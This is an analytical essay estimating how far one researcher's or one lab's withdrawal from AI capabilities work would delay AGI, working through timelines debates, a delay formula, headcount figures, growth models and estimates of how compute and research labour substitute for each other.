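# How much one researcher's or one lab's withdrawal from AI capabilities work delays AGI

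## What is being estimated, and why people disagree about it

Some of the people who fear advanced artificial intelligence have the skills to build it, and must decide whether to join a leading AI company or, if they already work at one, whether to resign. One reason to stay out or resign is that if fewer able people work on making AI more powerful, the most dangerous systems should arrive later, giving everyone more time to learn how to control them. The usual reply is that one person's absence changes almost nothing, because thousands of others do the same work, the company hires a replacement, and the supply of computing power limits how fast any of them can go.

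Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher at Anthropic, faced this choice and resigned in September 2026. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* gives his field as pretraining, the stage in which a model learns general abilities from a huge body of data, so his work was the kind that makes systems more capable. He left the industry after three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he had been at Anthropic for four months and left two months before his shares would have vested. He says colleagues who see the same dangers stay because they believe a competitor will move faster if they stop.

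Coxon may have been right to leave, whatever effect his leaving had on when AGI arrives. People can refuse to take part in something on principle, and no estimate of delay bears on that. *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026) reports that he also urged other researchers to consider taking "this moment to call for different conditions", which is an appeal for many people to act at once. How much one withdrawal delays AGI is a narrower question. Its answer is, at least in principle, a length of time, and much of the disagreement comes from people answering slightly different versions of the question.

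### The terms

Capabilities research is work whose purpose or main effect is to make AI systems able to do more, as opposed to making them safe. Finding a way to train an equally good model with half the computing power is capabilities research, while working out how to tell whether a model is deceiving its users is safety research. Plenty of work does both, and people draw the line in different places. For its 2023 collection *Anonymous advice*, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours asked eleven unnamed experts about capabilities jobs. One calls the distinction too fuzzy to be much use. Another singles out work on the bottlenecks to more general AI, above all the efficient training of large models, and leaves out most academic machine learning. On that view, many researchers who improve AI systems for a living have hardly any effect on when AGI arrives.

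Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people. Some people use a less demanding definition. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that after OpenAI introduced its Astra model in 2026, Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived". On that view, withdrawing from capabilities work can delay only later advances, while the stricter definition leaves AGI's arrival date open.

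The arrival date is the date on which someone first builds AGI. Nobody knows it, so it can only be estimated as a spread of probabilities over many possible dates. That spread can be wide. For example, Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies today's systems, told Lazarus in May 2023 that AI might become smarter than people in "maybe 20 years, maybe five years" (*The godfather of AI*, 2023).

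Suppose somebody gives AGI a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each of the next ten years. A one-day delay shifts the whole cumulative probability curve one day later, which lowers the chance that AGI arrives before a given date within the decade by about 0.03 percentage points, or one chance in 3,650. Being unsure of the arrival date by years does not make the delay uncertain by years, because the same uncertainty applies whether or not the researcher withdraws. But it does make a shift this small impossible to observe, so any figure for it has to be calculated.

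A uniform slide is only the simplest case. One of the experts who wrote for 80,000 Hours imagines an insight that brings AGI six months sooner. If a researcher has a 1 per cent chance of having such an idea, that person's absence delays AGI by a little under two days on average. A guaranteed two-day delay has about the same average, but here the absence causes no delay 99 times in 100. People who believe in large effects often seem to be thinking of the one case in which the delay is six months.

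The counterfactual effect of an act is the difference between what happens and what would have happened if the person or lab had acted differently. If a researcher finds a better training method in March and a rival would have found it in May, the effect is that the method can be used two months earlier, however good it is.

The marginal effect here is the difference one more or one fewer researcher makes, with everyone else's choices held fixed. An 80,000 Hours contributor expresses it as a fraction. Around 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, in 2021, so one more person adds 1/6,000. The effect of a whole company is a different quantity. Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, separates the two when he explains why he took a job at a lab despite his fears about AI. He counts faster timelines among the harms Anthropic does, but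 thinks the company does more good than harm. He adds that even if he thought it did more harm, that would not settle whether he should work there, provided his own presence did good.

### The argument of 2023

Much of the present dispute took shape in a few months of 2023. In February, *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), from the AI safety company Conjecture, argued against the idea that a piece of capabilities work matters little if others will do it soon anyway. It was a response to Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had defended work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Christiano expected safety research to contribute only a small part of total capabilities progress, because safety researchers are few, they are not trying to speed anything up, and extra people working at the same time add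 less and less.

Conjecture replied that few researchers work at the cutting edge and that what seems obvious to one may not occur to the others. Its example was chain-of-thought prompting, which means having a model write out its reasoning step by step. By Conjecture's account, the technique took a few years to spread beyond a small circle around the text game AI Dungeon. This is a good example, but it comes from a period when, as Conjecture grants, the market put little pressure on the field, so it is a weaker guide to the years after ChatGPT.

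Hinton left Google at the beginning of May. He told Cade Metz of the New York Times that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse: If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have" (quoted in Prakash, 2023, *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ just quit Google*). Talking to Lazarus the same week, he called it "the standard excuse" and said he had no real regrets. He left because he wanted to speak freely and, at 75, found the technical work harder, not to slow AI down. He saw no chance of a pause because China would not join one. His remark is still the most quotable version of the case against withdrawal, but it leaves out when somebody else would have done the work, and the delay is the time between that date and the date Hinton did it.

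Later that month Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, posted a short appeal titled *Request* on the forum LessWrong (Soares, 2023). He called pushing the frontier of AI capabilities "highly anti-social" and asked everyone doing so directly and on purpose to stop until researchers understand what they are making. He thinks humanity must build AGI eventually. He exempted safety researchers whose work sometimes advances capabilities as a side effect.

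One commenter pressed Soares on how much harm such a side effect does, giving the example of a group that tested GPT-4 for dangerous abilities and may have inspired AutoGPT, a program that had the model work on tasks by itself. Others were building similar tools at the time, so the commenter estimated a difference of at most a few weeks. Soares restated whom the request was for but gave no estimate of his own. Another commenter asked why the request should have any effect "given that China exists".

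The fullest reply came on 20 October 2023 from a LessWrong user who writes as 307th. 307th (2023), in *I Would Have Solved Alignment*, sorts attempts to slow AI by whom they bind:

- Government enforcement binds everyone in a country, or in the world, whether or not they worry about AI.
- Voluntary coordination, such as an agreement among OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic to halt for a time, reaches only organisations that already worry.
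- Individual withdrawal reaches only the person who withdraws.

All three came up in 2026. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition that July for the US government to support a mechanism to "deliberately pace" development, and that in September OpenAI's top scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said he expected developers to slow down voluntarily. Coxon resigned a day after Pachocki's statement.

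307th objects only to individual withdrawal, mainly because of its downsides, such as leaving labs with fewer people who care about safety. Near the start of the post, 307th calls the slowdown "minor", but later leaves readers to judge its size for themselves. The argument therefore weighs the downsides against a benefit it doesn't quantify. Soares had earlier argued the opposite side, also without estimating the slowdown.

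In a separate comment, 307th granted for the sake of argument that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had together brought superintelligence one to five years closer, and still thought the world was better off with them. That figure is a concession rather than an estimate, and it covers three whole companies, so it has no direct bearing on a student who decides against a doctorate. 307th's more useful point is that Google Brain, Meta and Nvidia would probably have led the field without those three labs, so the labs' effect should be measured against a field with other leaders.

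### Four kinds of withdrawal

"Individual withdrawal" covers several acts that work in different ways, and an estimate for one can be badly wrong for another.

Declining to join a lab is the least visible form of withdrawal. The lab hires the next candidate on its list, and the loss is how much less that candidate contributes than the person who declined would have, plus whatever the replacement would otherwise have done for the field.

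Quitting removes someone who already knows the lab's methods and code, which a newcomer needs time to learn. The effect also depends on where the person goes next, since a researcher who moves from one leading lab to another takes very little away from the field as a whole. If the resignation is public, the attention it draws may affect the date of AGI separately from the loss of the researcher's work. Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026).

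Keeping a result unpublished removes no labour, because the researcher keeps working and withholds only the result. MIRI made this its default in 2018, and in *Please stop publishing ideas/insights/research about AI*, Leake (2024) asked others to do the same with nearly all ideas about AI. The delay lasts until someone else has the same idea. Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who commented on 307th's post, sees this as a reason for silence. He argues that if an idea really is necessary for AGI, someone will eventually publish it, and he can discuss it openly then. A lab that publishes nothing still uses what its staff discover, so a researcher who wanted to slow the lab's own progress would have to keep the idea from the employer too.

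When a whole lab stops, it removes people, computing power and money together, along with the pressure it puts on its rivals. This doesn't fit neatly into 307th's scheme, because the stop is voluntary but not coordinated with anyone. Multiplying the effect of one resignation by the number of staff would give the wrong answer, because that effect is calculated on the assumption that the employer carries on. Still, a stop by one lab may achieve less than the lab's size suggests. Hinton told Lazarus that Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, was "quite concerned" about the dangers but did not think that OpenAI's stopping research would solve them.

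### The chain of factors

For a single researcher the estimate is a product. It starts from the length of time the person would have spent on capabilities research:

delay = working time × share × weight × talent × fraction not replaced × fraction not rediscovered × pass-through

The terms multiply, so several modest discounts together shrink the estimate considerably. If weight, replacement, rediscovery and pass-through each halve it, the result is one-sixteenth of the original figure. If the researcher is also worth ten average colleagues, the result is five-eighths of the original.

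The share of labour is one divided by the number of people whose work advances the field, and it depends heavily on who is counted. Many of the 6,000 conference authors of 2021 worked far from the frontier.

The weight of labour is how much progress slows when the field loses one per cent of its researchers. If people were the only input, progress might slow by close to one per cent. Most of the AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* named the time it takes to run experiments as the main constraint, and one described a backlog of work already waiting for computing power. Where there is such a backlog, losing a researcher slows progress by less than that researcher's share of the workforce.

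An estimate that assumes every researcher is average has to be adjusted for talent. One 80,000 Hours contributor says that the marginal impact of an engineer or researcher is "usually small", and another says that top people "single handedly contribute to large amounts of total progress". These claims seem flatly opposed, but both could be right if the first describes most researchers and the second describes a few exceptional ones.

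Replacement occurs when someone who would otherwise have done something else fills the leaver's place. Rediscovery is the extent to which others find the ideas the leaver would have found, and how soon they do so. Even if a lab fails to replace a researcher, it can still read the missing idea in a rival's paper three months later.

Pass-through is the fraction of a delay in today's progress that becomes a delay in the arrival of AGI. Conjecture argues that a small step up an exponential curve early on has large consequences later, which would make pass-through greater than one. Exponential growth alone does not have this effect, because a step that puts the field two days ahead leaves it two days ahead for good, even though the gap in capability widens. The lead in time grows only if the early advance speeds up later work, for instance by drawing in investment.

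The factors are also not independent. A researcher with ten times the usual output is probably also the hardest to replace and the most likely to have ideas that nobody else was about to have. Multiplying averages therefore tends to understate the effect of a few top researchers and overstate it for almost everyone else.

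## The basic calculation: from one researcher's share to hours of delay

A first estimate needs only three of the factors in the chain: how long the researcher would have kept working, what share of the field's labour they supply, and how strongly progress depends on labour. Setting every other factor to one assumes that the researcher is average, nobody replaces them, nobody else finds the ideas they would have had, and an hour of delay now delays AGI by an hour. With reasonable inputs, the estimated delay is about an hour.

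### Deriving the formula

AI systems improve partly because companies train them with more computing power and partly because researchers find methods that get better results from the same amount. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of ability. If a new method halves the compute needed, efficiency doubles. By one simple measure in the paper, the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

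Effective compute is efficiency multiplied by the computing power used. A lab can double it by using twice as many chips or by finding a method that is twice as efficient. Suppose that AGI arrives when the best model's effective compute reaches some fixed level. Nobody knows that level, but the derivation requires only T, the number of years the field would take to reach it if nobody withdrew.

1. Effective compute is a product, so its growth rate is the sum of two growth rates, one for computing power and one for algorithms. Call the algorithms' share of that sum s.
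2. Remove a fraction δ of the researchers. The labour elasticity, ε, is the percentage change in the speed of algorithmic progress when research labour changes by one per cent, so algorithmic progress slows by a fraction ε × δ.
3. Computing power keeps growing as before, so progress as a whole slows by s × ε × δ.
4. The distance left to cover is the same, and at the lower speed it takes T / (1 − sεδ) years. For a small δ that is very nearly T × (1 + sεδ).

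Subtracting the original T leaves the delay:

delay ≈ T × s × ε × δ

In a field of N researchers who contribute equally, δ is 1/N for one researcher. The product s × ε is the "weight of labour" in the longer chain of factors.

Of these inputs, s is the best known. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates that algorithmic efficiency at the frontier improves 2.5-fold to tenfold each year (one estimate for small models is as low as 1.5-fold). They also cite fourfold to fivefold annual growth in training compute. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms supply roughly 0.4 to 0.6 of their combined growth at the frontier.

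### One researcher in 5,000

This example assumes a field of 5,000 equally productive researchers, four years to AGI, an s of 0.5 and an ε of 0.3. None of these values is a measurement of the actual field, though 0.5 is in the middle of the range just given. An ε of 0.3 means that losing 10 per cent of researchers slows algorithmic progress by about 3 per cent. Under some standard assumptions, an input's elasticity equals its share of cost, and Cunningham and colleagues cite a figure that puts researchers' salaries at a third of model training costs, which is close to 0.3.

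Four years is about 35,000 hours. Multiplying half of that by 0.3 gives roughly 5,260 hours, the total delay if the effect of one researcher were simply scaled up to all 5,000. Dividing by 5,000 gives 1.05 hours, or 63 minutes, per researcher.

This calculation assumes the field stays at 5,000 people for four years, which is unrealistic. If the field doubles every year, a person who is one in 5,000 today is one in 10,000 after a year and one in 80,000 after four. Over the four years, this shrinking share adds up to the equivalent of 1.35 years at the original share, and the delay falls to 21 minutes. If the field triples every year, the delay falls to 14 minutes.

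Growth this fast has been normal at the leading labs. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that total staff at these labs grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025, and *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* finds that some frontier companies have at least doubled their employees every year. The Information reported that in a single year Anthropic grew from 85 people to 300 and OpenAI from 375 to 770. The capabilities field as a whole may be growing more slowly, because some of the people a lab hires were already doing the same work elsewhere.

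Because the inputs multiply, doubling any of them doubles the answer, except for the headcount, where doubling halves it. Some inputs could plausibly be further from their example values than others. The table changes one input at a time, with the field at a constant size.

| Input | Value in the example | Value giving a shorter delay | Value giving a longer delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years to AGI (T) | 4 | 2 years: 32 minutes | 10 years: 2.6 hours |
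| Share of progress from algorithms (s) | 0.5 | 0.4: 50 minutes | 0.6: 1.3 hours |
| Labour elasticity (ε) | 0.3 | 0.1: 21 minutes | 0.8: 2.8 hours |
| Number of researchers (N) | 5,000 | 20,000: 16 minutes | 1,000: 5.3 hours |

The delay depends most on the headcount, then on ε and T, and hardly at all on s. It ranges from about two minutes, if every value is chosen to shorten it, to 42 hours, if every value is chosen to lengthen it. So the formula on its own can't support a claim that an average researcher's withdrawal delays AGI by weeks.

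The 0.8 comes from *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (Douglas and Verstyuk, 2025), which models the output of AI research as a combination of computing capital and people, each with a fixed elasticity, where the two elasticities add up to one. The paper gives people 0.8 and computing 0.2 because payroll takes about 80 per cent of the value produced by American research and development organisations. Douglas and Verstyuk didn't fit these values to the record of AI progress, but the resulting curve follows several decades of papers, patents and benchmark scores reasonably well. However, a payroll share from research organisations in general is a doubtful guide to a frontier AI lab. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026 and $3.2 billion on staff, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per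 Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). These figures don't give a clean research share, because some of the computing serves customers and some of the staff sell to them, but they suggest that 0.8 is an upper limit.

The hour of delay can also be expressed as a quantity of research. If efficiency triples every year, it rises 81-fold over four years. On the example's numbers, the absence of one researcher leaves it about 0.026 per cent lower than it would have been. A lasting gain of 1 per cent would save about 40 hours.

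If 5,000 researchers cost a million dollars each per year (a round number) and efficiency triples every year, each 1 per cent gain costs about $45 million in staff alone. Many people who train models would say they have found a 1 per cent gain at some point, but at that average cost, most of these gains must be worth less than they seemed. Gains on a small model may not carry over to a large one, gains may overlap, and several teams may find the same one in the same month. Still, evidence that the one-hour estimate is too low would most likely come from gains like these. A researcher who found a 1 per cent gain at full scale that nobody else was going to find has contributed nearly 40 times the average from that gain alone.

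### Who counts as a researcher

There is no public count of capabilities researchers, only figures for total staff that companies disclose or the press finds out. EconoTimes, drawing on Anthropic's registration filing, reports that the company had about 5,300 employees on 30 September 2026, up from roughly 940 at the end of 2024. That is growth by a factor of 2.7 a year. Dear Hueman's *OpenAI Plans to Nearly Double Staff to 8,000* (2026) relays a Financial Times report from March that OpenAI had around 4,500 staff and planned to reach about 8,000 by the end of the year.

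These two companies alone would then have between 10,000 and 13,000 employees, not counting Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese labs. Most of those people don't do capabilities research. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, studied job advertisements and found that sales and related work was the largest hiring category at both OpenAI and Anthropic. Different companies' totals are also hard to add up because they may not cover the same roles. According to the notes to Epoch AI's database of AI companies, OpenAI's total includes many support staff, while people in the same roles at Google may not be counted in its AI division. Cunningham and colleagues include a breakdown of staff into researchers and engineers among the figures they would like the labs to publish.

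If a quarter of the staff at OpenAI and Anthropic work on capabilities, that is about 2,500 to 3,300 people at the two labs, and 5,000 is a reasonable round figure across all frontier labs. The quarter is a guess, though, and totals of 2,000 or 15,000 would be hard to refute.

Douglas and Verstyuk count far more widely, using everyone in America whose occupation is related to computer science. If that were a million people, the delay would be under half a minute with the example's other inputs, and just over 50 seconds with their higher elasticity. A contributor to 80,000 Hours used 6,000 conference authors, which would give a delay of 53 minutes.

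No one of these counts suits every researcher, because dividing by N is only right if the N people contribute equally, and the wider the count, the less true that is. Suppose 50,000 people do some kind of AI research, and 5,000 of them, at the frontier, produce 80 per cent of the progress that matters for AGI. Each of the 5,000 then supplies one part in 6,250 of that progress, and each of the other 45,000 supplies one part in 225,000. With the example's other inputs, a frontier researcher's absence delays AGI by 50 minutes and anyone else's delays it by about a minute and a half. Making the count ten times larger barely changes the answer for the frontier researcher. It mostly adds people whose withdrawal would make no practical difference, probably including most doctoral students in machine learning.

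So the headcount is less uncertain than it looks in the table, once we specify whose absence we mean. For someone who works on training methods at a leading lab, the relevant number is in the thousands.

### Duplicated work and harder ideas

The formula treats ε as a given. To see where it might come from, and what happens in a growing field, it helps to have a model of how researchers turn effort into discoveries. The one most economists start from is Charles Jones's growth model of 1995, which Cunningham and colleagues apply to AI:

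Ȧ = θ A^φ L^λ

A is the stock of knowledge, which here means algorithmic efficiency. Ȧ, with a dot, is the speed at which A increases. L is the number of researchers, and θ (theta) is a constant that sets the units. The two exponents express the model's economic assumptions.

λ (lambda) describes what happens when more people work at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make discoveries twice as fast. If λ is below 1 they get in each other's way, mostly by finding the same things. A commenter on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D*, a post about how fast automated research could go, suggested that a thousand groups working in parallel might produce the same 20 insights 50 times over. The reply was that the penalty could indeed be severe. With λ at 0.4, having 50 times as many workers is worth no more than having the original ones work five times as fast.

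Duplication also means that the last researcher to join the field adds less than the average one, because others would have found some of the same results anyway. With λ at 0.4, the last researcher adds 40 per cent as much as the average. λ and ε are equal if people are the only input to research, but ε is lower if researchers also need computing power for experiments, because a person who leaves frees some of it for colleagues.

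φ (phi) describes how past discoveries affect the next ones. If φ is 1, a team of constant size improves efficiency by the same percentage every year for ever. If φ is below 1, ideas get harder to find, and the team's percentage gains shrink unless it grows. Cunningham and colleagues, who write the exponent as 1 − β, report that in industries from agriculture to semiconductors it is well below 1, and that studies of software and AI have not found it above 1 either.

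The two exponents are hard to estimate separately because we can calculate only the ratio λ / (1 − φ) from steady growth. This ratio equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume for their calibration that efficiency and research effort both triple each year, so their ratio is 1. A ratio of 1 fits both no duplication (λ of 1) with a φ of zero and heavy duplication (λ of 0.4) with a φ of 0.6.

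Fortunately the delay depends on them much less than one might expect. Suppose that labour is the only input and that it grows at a rate n, so that L is L₀e^(nt) after t years. Moving all the A terms to one side gives

A^(−φ) Ȧ = θ L^λ

The left-hand side contains only A and the right-hand side only labour. Adding up both sides over time shows that efficiency reaches a given level when the running total of L^λ reaches a given amount. That amount depends on φ but not on whether anyone withdraws, so for a given date φ doesn't affect the comparison.

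Now remove a constant fraction δ of researchers from the start. The accumulated total grows more slowly by a factor of (1 − δ)^λ, and solving for the extra time needed gives, for small δ,

delay ≈ (δ / n) × (1 − e^(−λnt))

When t is small, the delay is close to λ × δ × t, which is the earlier formula with ε equal to λ and all progress coming from algorithms. As t grows, the delay levels off at δ/n, and λ affects only how soon that happens.

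The delay approaches this limit because a workforce that is smaller by a fraction δ and grows at rate n is the same size as the full workforce was δ/n years earlier. The smaller field eventually follows the same path as the larger one, δ/n years behind. Heavy duplication has two effects that cancel in the long run. Each missing researcher matters less, but the field's growth also speeds research up less, so lost ground takes longer to recover.

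For a field that doubles yearly, n is 0.69, and a permanent loss of one part in 5,000 delays progress by at most two and a half hours. After four years, the delay reaches 2.4 hours with no duplication and 1.7 hours with λ at 0.4. These figures are higher than the 21 minutes partly because this calculation attributes all progress to labour and none to computing power.

These figures also assume that the missing fraction of researchers stays constant. In a field that doubles every year, that would require one person to withdraw now, a second a year later, and 16 in all by the end of the fourth year. This could happen if opposition to the work deterred a fixed proportion of each year's recruits. A single person who leaves is a shrinking fraction of the field, so the model gives a shorter delay. If λ is 1, the field has lost four person-years of work after four years, but it then has 80,000 researchers,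 who can make up the loss in 26 minutes. Restoring the discount for computing power (s of 0.5, ε of 0.3) reduces the delay to about four minutes.

This is a fifth of the earlier 21. The basic formula treats progress lost in the first year as permanently lost, while in Jones's model a bigger workforce makes up most of it later. Which is closer to the truth depends on whether the field keeps doubling until AGI arrives, and hiring on that scale can't continue for long.

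### Other people's guesses

Few people have explicitly estimated how much one researcher's absence would delay AGI. Guesses about losing a sizeable part of the field are more common. Shortly before GPT-4 came out, a commenter in a forum debate about whether worried researchers should stay out of capabilities work considered what would happen if the 20 per cent of capabilities researchers most concerned about alignment (making AI pursue the goals its makers intend) all switched to alignment work. The commenter guessed that this would add about 5 to 10 per cent to the time remaining before AGI. The slowdown would be much less than 20 per cent, the commenter argued, because adding researchers brings diminishing returns and because research drives only half of progress, while computing power drives the other half.

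This guess implies an elasticity of roughly 0.2 to 0.45. If the time to AGI grows by 5 per cent, speed falls to 1/1.05, or 95.2 per cent of what it was. The elasticity is the exponent that turns a workforce of 0.8 into a speed of 0.952, which is 0.22. If the time grows by 10 per cent, the exponent is 0.43.

However, that figure relates labour to overall progress, so it corresponds to s × ε in the formula. The commenter assumed that half of all progress comes from computing power and would continue regardless. Algorithmic progress would then have to slow by more to produce the same overall effect, which puts ε itself between about 0.45 and 0.9. The commenter therefore gave labour considerably more weight than the 0.3 in the example does. For one researcher in 5,000, with four years to go until AGI, the guess implies a delay of one and a half to three hours.

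The commenter offered no data, so the agreement to within a factor of three is only weak confirmation. The commenter used the 5 to 10 per cent figure to argue against leaving, calling it a "small slowdown" for which alignment-minded researchers would give up their influence over everyone else in the field. But if AGI is ten years away, the delay is six months to a year, which many people worried about AI would consider a great deal even if they accept the estimate. If it is four years away, the delay is two to five months.

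Someone in the same debate claimed more bluntly that a bright doctoral candidate who stays out of the field has about zero effect. Another participant agreed that the effect would be tiny but objected that, by that standard, almost everyone's expected effect on anything large is about zero, including one more person's effect on solving alignment. If a researcher is choosing between two careers that would each shift something important by an hour, it makes no sense to round one effect down to zero and count the other.

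### What the hour leaves out

Four simplifications remain, and they don't all push in the same direction.

The researcher in the example is average. One who produces ten times as much would account for ten and a half hours of delay. A researcher would have to produce nearly 700 times as much as the average to account for a month.

The example also assumes the researcher's position stays empty for four years, but a lab short of staff would fill it. If the lab hires someone from outside the field who does the job 80 per cent as well, the delay falls from 63 minutes to 13.

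An hour lost today counts as an hour's delay in AGI's arrival. The actual delay could be shorter, because a growing field can make up some of the lost time, as the person-years calculation showed. It would be longer if the loss also postponed investment.

Finally, the calculation treats everyone at the frontier as one team that shares its discoveries. Labs keep much of their work to themselves, which changes the headcount to use. If a single lab is ahead, uses only its own discoveries and employs 1,000 capabilities researchers, each of them supplies a thousandth of the work that determines when AGI arrives, and one departure delays it by 5.3 hours. A researcher at a third-place lab that never catches up has no effect on the date unless the leader learns something from that lab or speeds up because of it.

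## How far computing power, not people, sets the pace

The one-hour estimate is based on an assumed labour elasticity of 0.3. If the real obstacle is a shortage of chips, the true elasticity is lower and one researcher's absence delays AGI by minutes. If good ideas are also in short supply, the elasticity could be higher.

### Why research uses so many chips

Nobody can prove in advance that a change to a language model will help. To test a new way of ordering the training data, for example, a researcher has to train one model with the change and one without it, then repeat the comparison with larger models, because some gains disappear as models grow and others appear only in large ones. Each run occupies chips for hours or weeks. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90 per cent of its 2024 research and development compute on experiments and only 10 per cent on final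 training runs.

Suppose a lab has 100 researchers who each want to run 20 experiments a year, but only enough chips to run 1,000 of those 2,000 experiments. When one researcher leaves, the lab still runs 1,000, because colleagues' experiments replace the ten that researcher would have run. If the replacements are 80 per cent as valuable, the lab loses 1 per cent of its researchers but only 0.2 per cent of its output, an elasticity of 0.2.

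If the same lab had chips to spare, nobody would be waiting for them, so all ten experiments would be lost and the elasticity would be 1. The effect of a departure therefore depends on the quality of the best experiments that a lab doesn't currently have the chips to run.

### What the production function implies for a leaver

Economists often describe two inputs that partly stand in for each other with a constant-elasticity production function. In AI research, the inputs are experiment compute, K, and the number of researchers, L:

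F = (γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

F is research effort, which replaces L in Jones's growth model. γ (gamma) is the weight on compute, between 0 and 1. σ (sigma), the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily a lab can replace one input with the other.

If σ is above 1, compute and people are substitutes, and a lab with enough chips could make progress with hardly any staff. If σ is exactly 1, the formula reduces to K^γ × L^(1−γ), and losing 1 per cent of researchers always reduces effort by the same percentage. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and whichever is scarcer limits the lab. In the extreme case where σ is zero, they work like lorries and drivers, where a firm with nine lorries gains nothing from a tenth driver.

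A researcher can estimate the effect of leaving without knowing σ, because σ makes almost no difference to how much research effort falls when one person leaves. The table shows the fall in research effort when researchers leave a lab whose labour elasticity starts at 0.3 and the number of chips stays the same.

| σ | 1 per cent of researchers leave | Half of researchers leave |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 0.3 per cent | 16 per cent |
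| 1 | 0.3 per cent | 19 per cent |
| 0.5 | 0.3 per cent | 23 per cent |
| 0.1 | 0.3 per cent | 43 per cent |

The effect of a single departure depends on the elasticity at the lab's current mix of people and chips. The one-hour estimate took this elasticity from people's share of the lab's costs. That is right if the lab spends its money well, because its managers would shift money between chips and salaries until the last dollar spent on each bought the same amount of progress. Cunningham and colleagues point out that even if a lab spends badly, the shares still show what its managers believe people and chips are worth. Labs that pay researchers very large salaries evidently believe that losing them would slow progress.

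σ matters more over several years, because it determines how the elasticity changes as the mix changes. Suppose experiment compute triples each year while the number of researchers doubles. After four years there is five times as much compute per researcher. With σ at 0.5, the labour elasticity rises from 0.3 to 0.68, because people have become the scarce input. With σ at 2.58 it falls to 0.14. People who say that research needs both chips and researchers usually mean this as a reason why one more researcher matters little. It supports that conclusion only if chips are the scarcer of the two and remain so.

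### An estimate from four labs

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first empirical estimate of σ for frontier AI research. They wanted to know whether AI systems that do research could speed up progress without more chips, but σ also affects what happens when human researchers leave.

They inferred σ from how labs responded to prices. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay between 2014 and 2024. If the two are easy substitutes, labs should have bought so many more chips per researcher that the share of spending on people fell. If they are complements, cheaper chips should have left labs spending a larger share on people. For a lab that minimises its costs, the relationship is

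ln(K/L) = σ × ln(w/r) + a constant,

where w is the wage and r is the price of compute. σ is the slope of the line through the data. Whitfill and Wu assembled 27 observations, each covering one lab in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek. The slope was 2.58, which makes compute and people strong substitutes.

They then replaced the amount of research compute with the number of experiments it could support near the scale of the lab's latest model, because a lab that trains ever larger models also has to run larger experiments to find out what works at that size. In practice, this meant adding training compute to the equation. The estimate of σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that people and large experiments are useful only in fixed proportions.

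The two estimates differ because the price of a unit of compute and the price of an experiment moved in opposite directions. Compute became cheaper, but frontier models grew so fast that the cost of an experiment scaled in proportion to them rose faster than wages. Over the same period, the share of spending on people fell. If labs were buying raw compute, they were switching to the cheaper input, as they would if compute could substitute for researchers. If they were buying large experiments, they kept buying them despite the rising price because they couldn't do without them.

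The choice of definition greatly changes the estimated delay from one researcher leaving. With σ at 0.5 and raw compute growing faster than staff, the labour elasticity rose to 0.68 in the four-year example above. If the lab can instead run only a constant number of large experiments while its staff doubles every year, each researcher's share falls to a sixteenth over the same period, and the elasticity drops from 0.3 to less than 0.03. The departure of one researcher in 5,000 would delay AGI by 2.4 hours in the first case and about five and a half minutes in the second.

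Whitfill and Wu don't say which version is right. The raw-compute version has better data, but if it were correct, adding training compute to the equation should have left σ unchanged. Instead, σ fell from 2.58 to around zero. This is a reason to doubt the raw-compute estimate, but it doesn't show that the other estimate is right.

The data are weak for both. The headcounts don't separate researchers from operations staff, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites. Whitfill and Wu had only one figure for the split between research and training compute, a report that OpenAI spent three times as much on training as on research in 2024. They applied that ratio to every lab in every year. A constant ratio implies a constant number of frontier experiments, and they warn that this estimate in particular "could be badly wrong". Using a constant ratio also puts the same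 series on both sides of the equation, so the very close fit of the frontier-experiments version is weak evidence for it.

The later estimate that OpenAI spent nine times as much compute on experiments as on final training runs shows how poorly anyone outside the labs knows this ratio. A constant ratio drops out of the calculation whatever its value, but if the ratio changed over the decade, both values of σ could be wrong.

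Whitfill and Wu reran the analysis in several ways. The frontier-experiments version always gave a value close to or below zero. The raw-compute version gave values both above and below 1, with 1.49 for the years since 2020 and 0.89 when they calculated compute prices differently. Whitfill and Wu also co-wrote Cunningham and colleagues' paper, which calls these findings inconclusive.

### Estimates from a forecasting model

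Some forecasters leave people out. In the main model of *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, algorithmic progress depends only on experiment compute, so a resignation delays nothing. An appendix adds human researchers. Leaving them out is a reasonable simplification for studying what happens when chip supply grows more slowly, but it can't be evidence that people don't matter, because the model assumes they don't.

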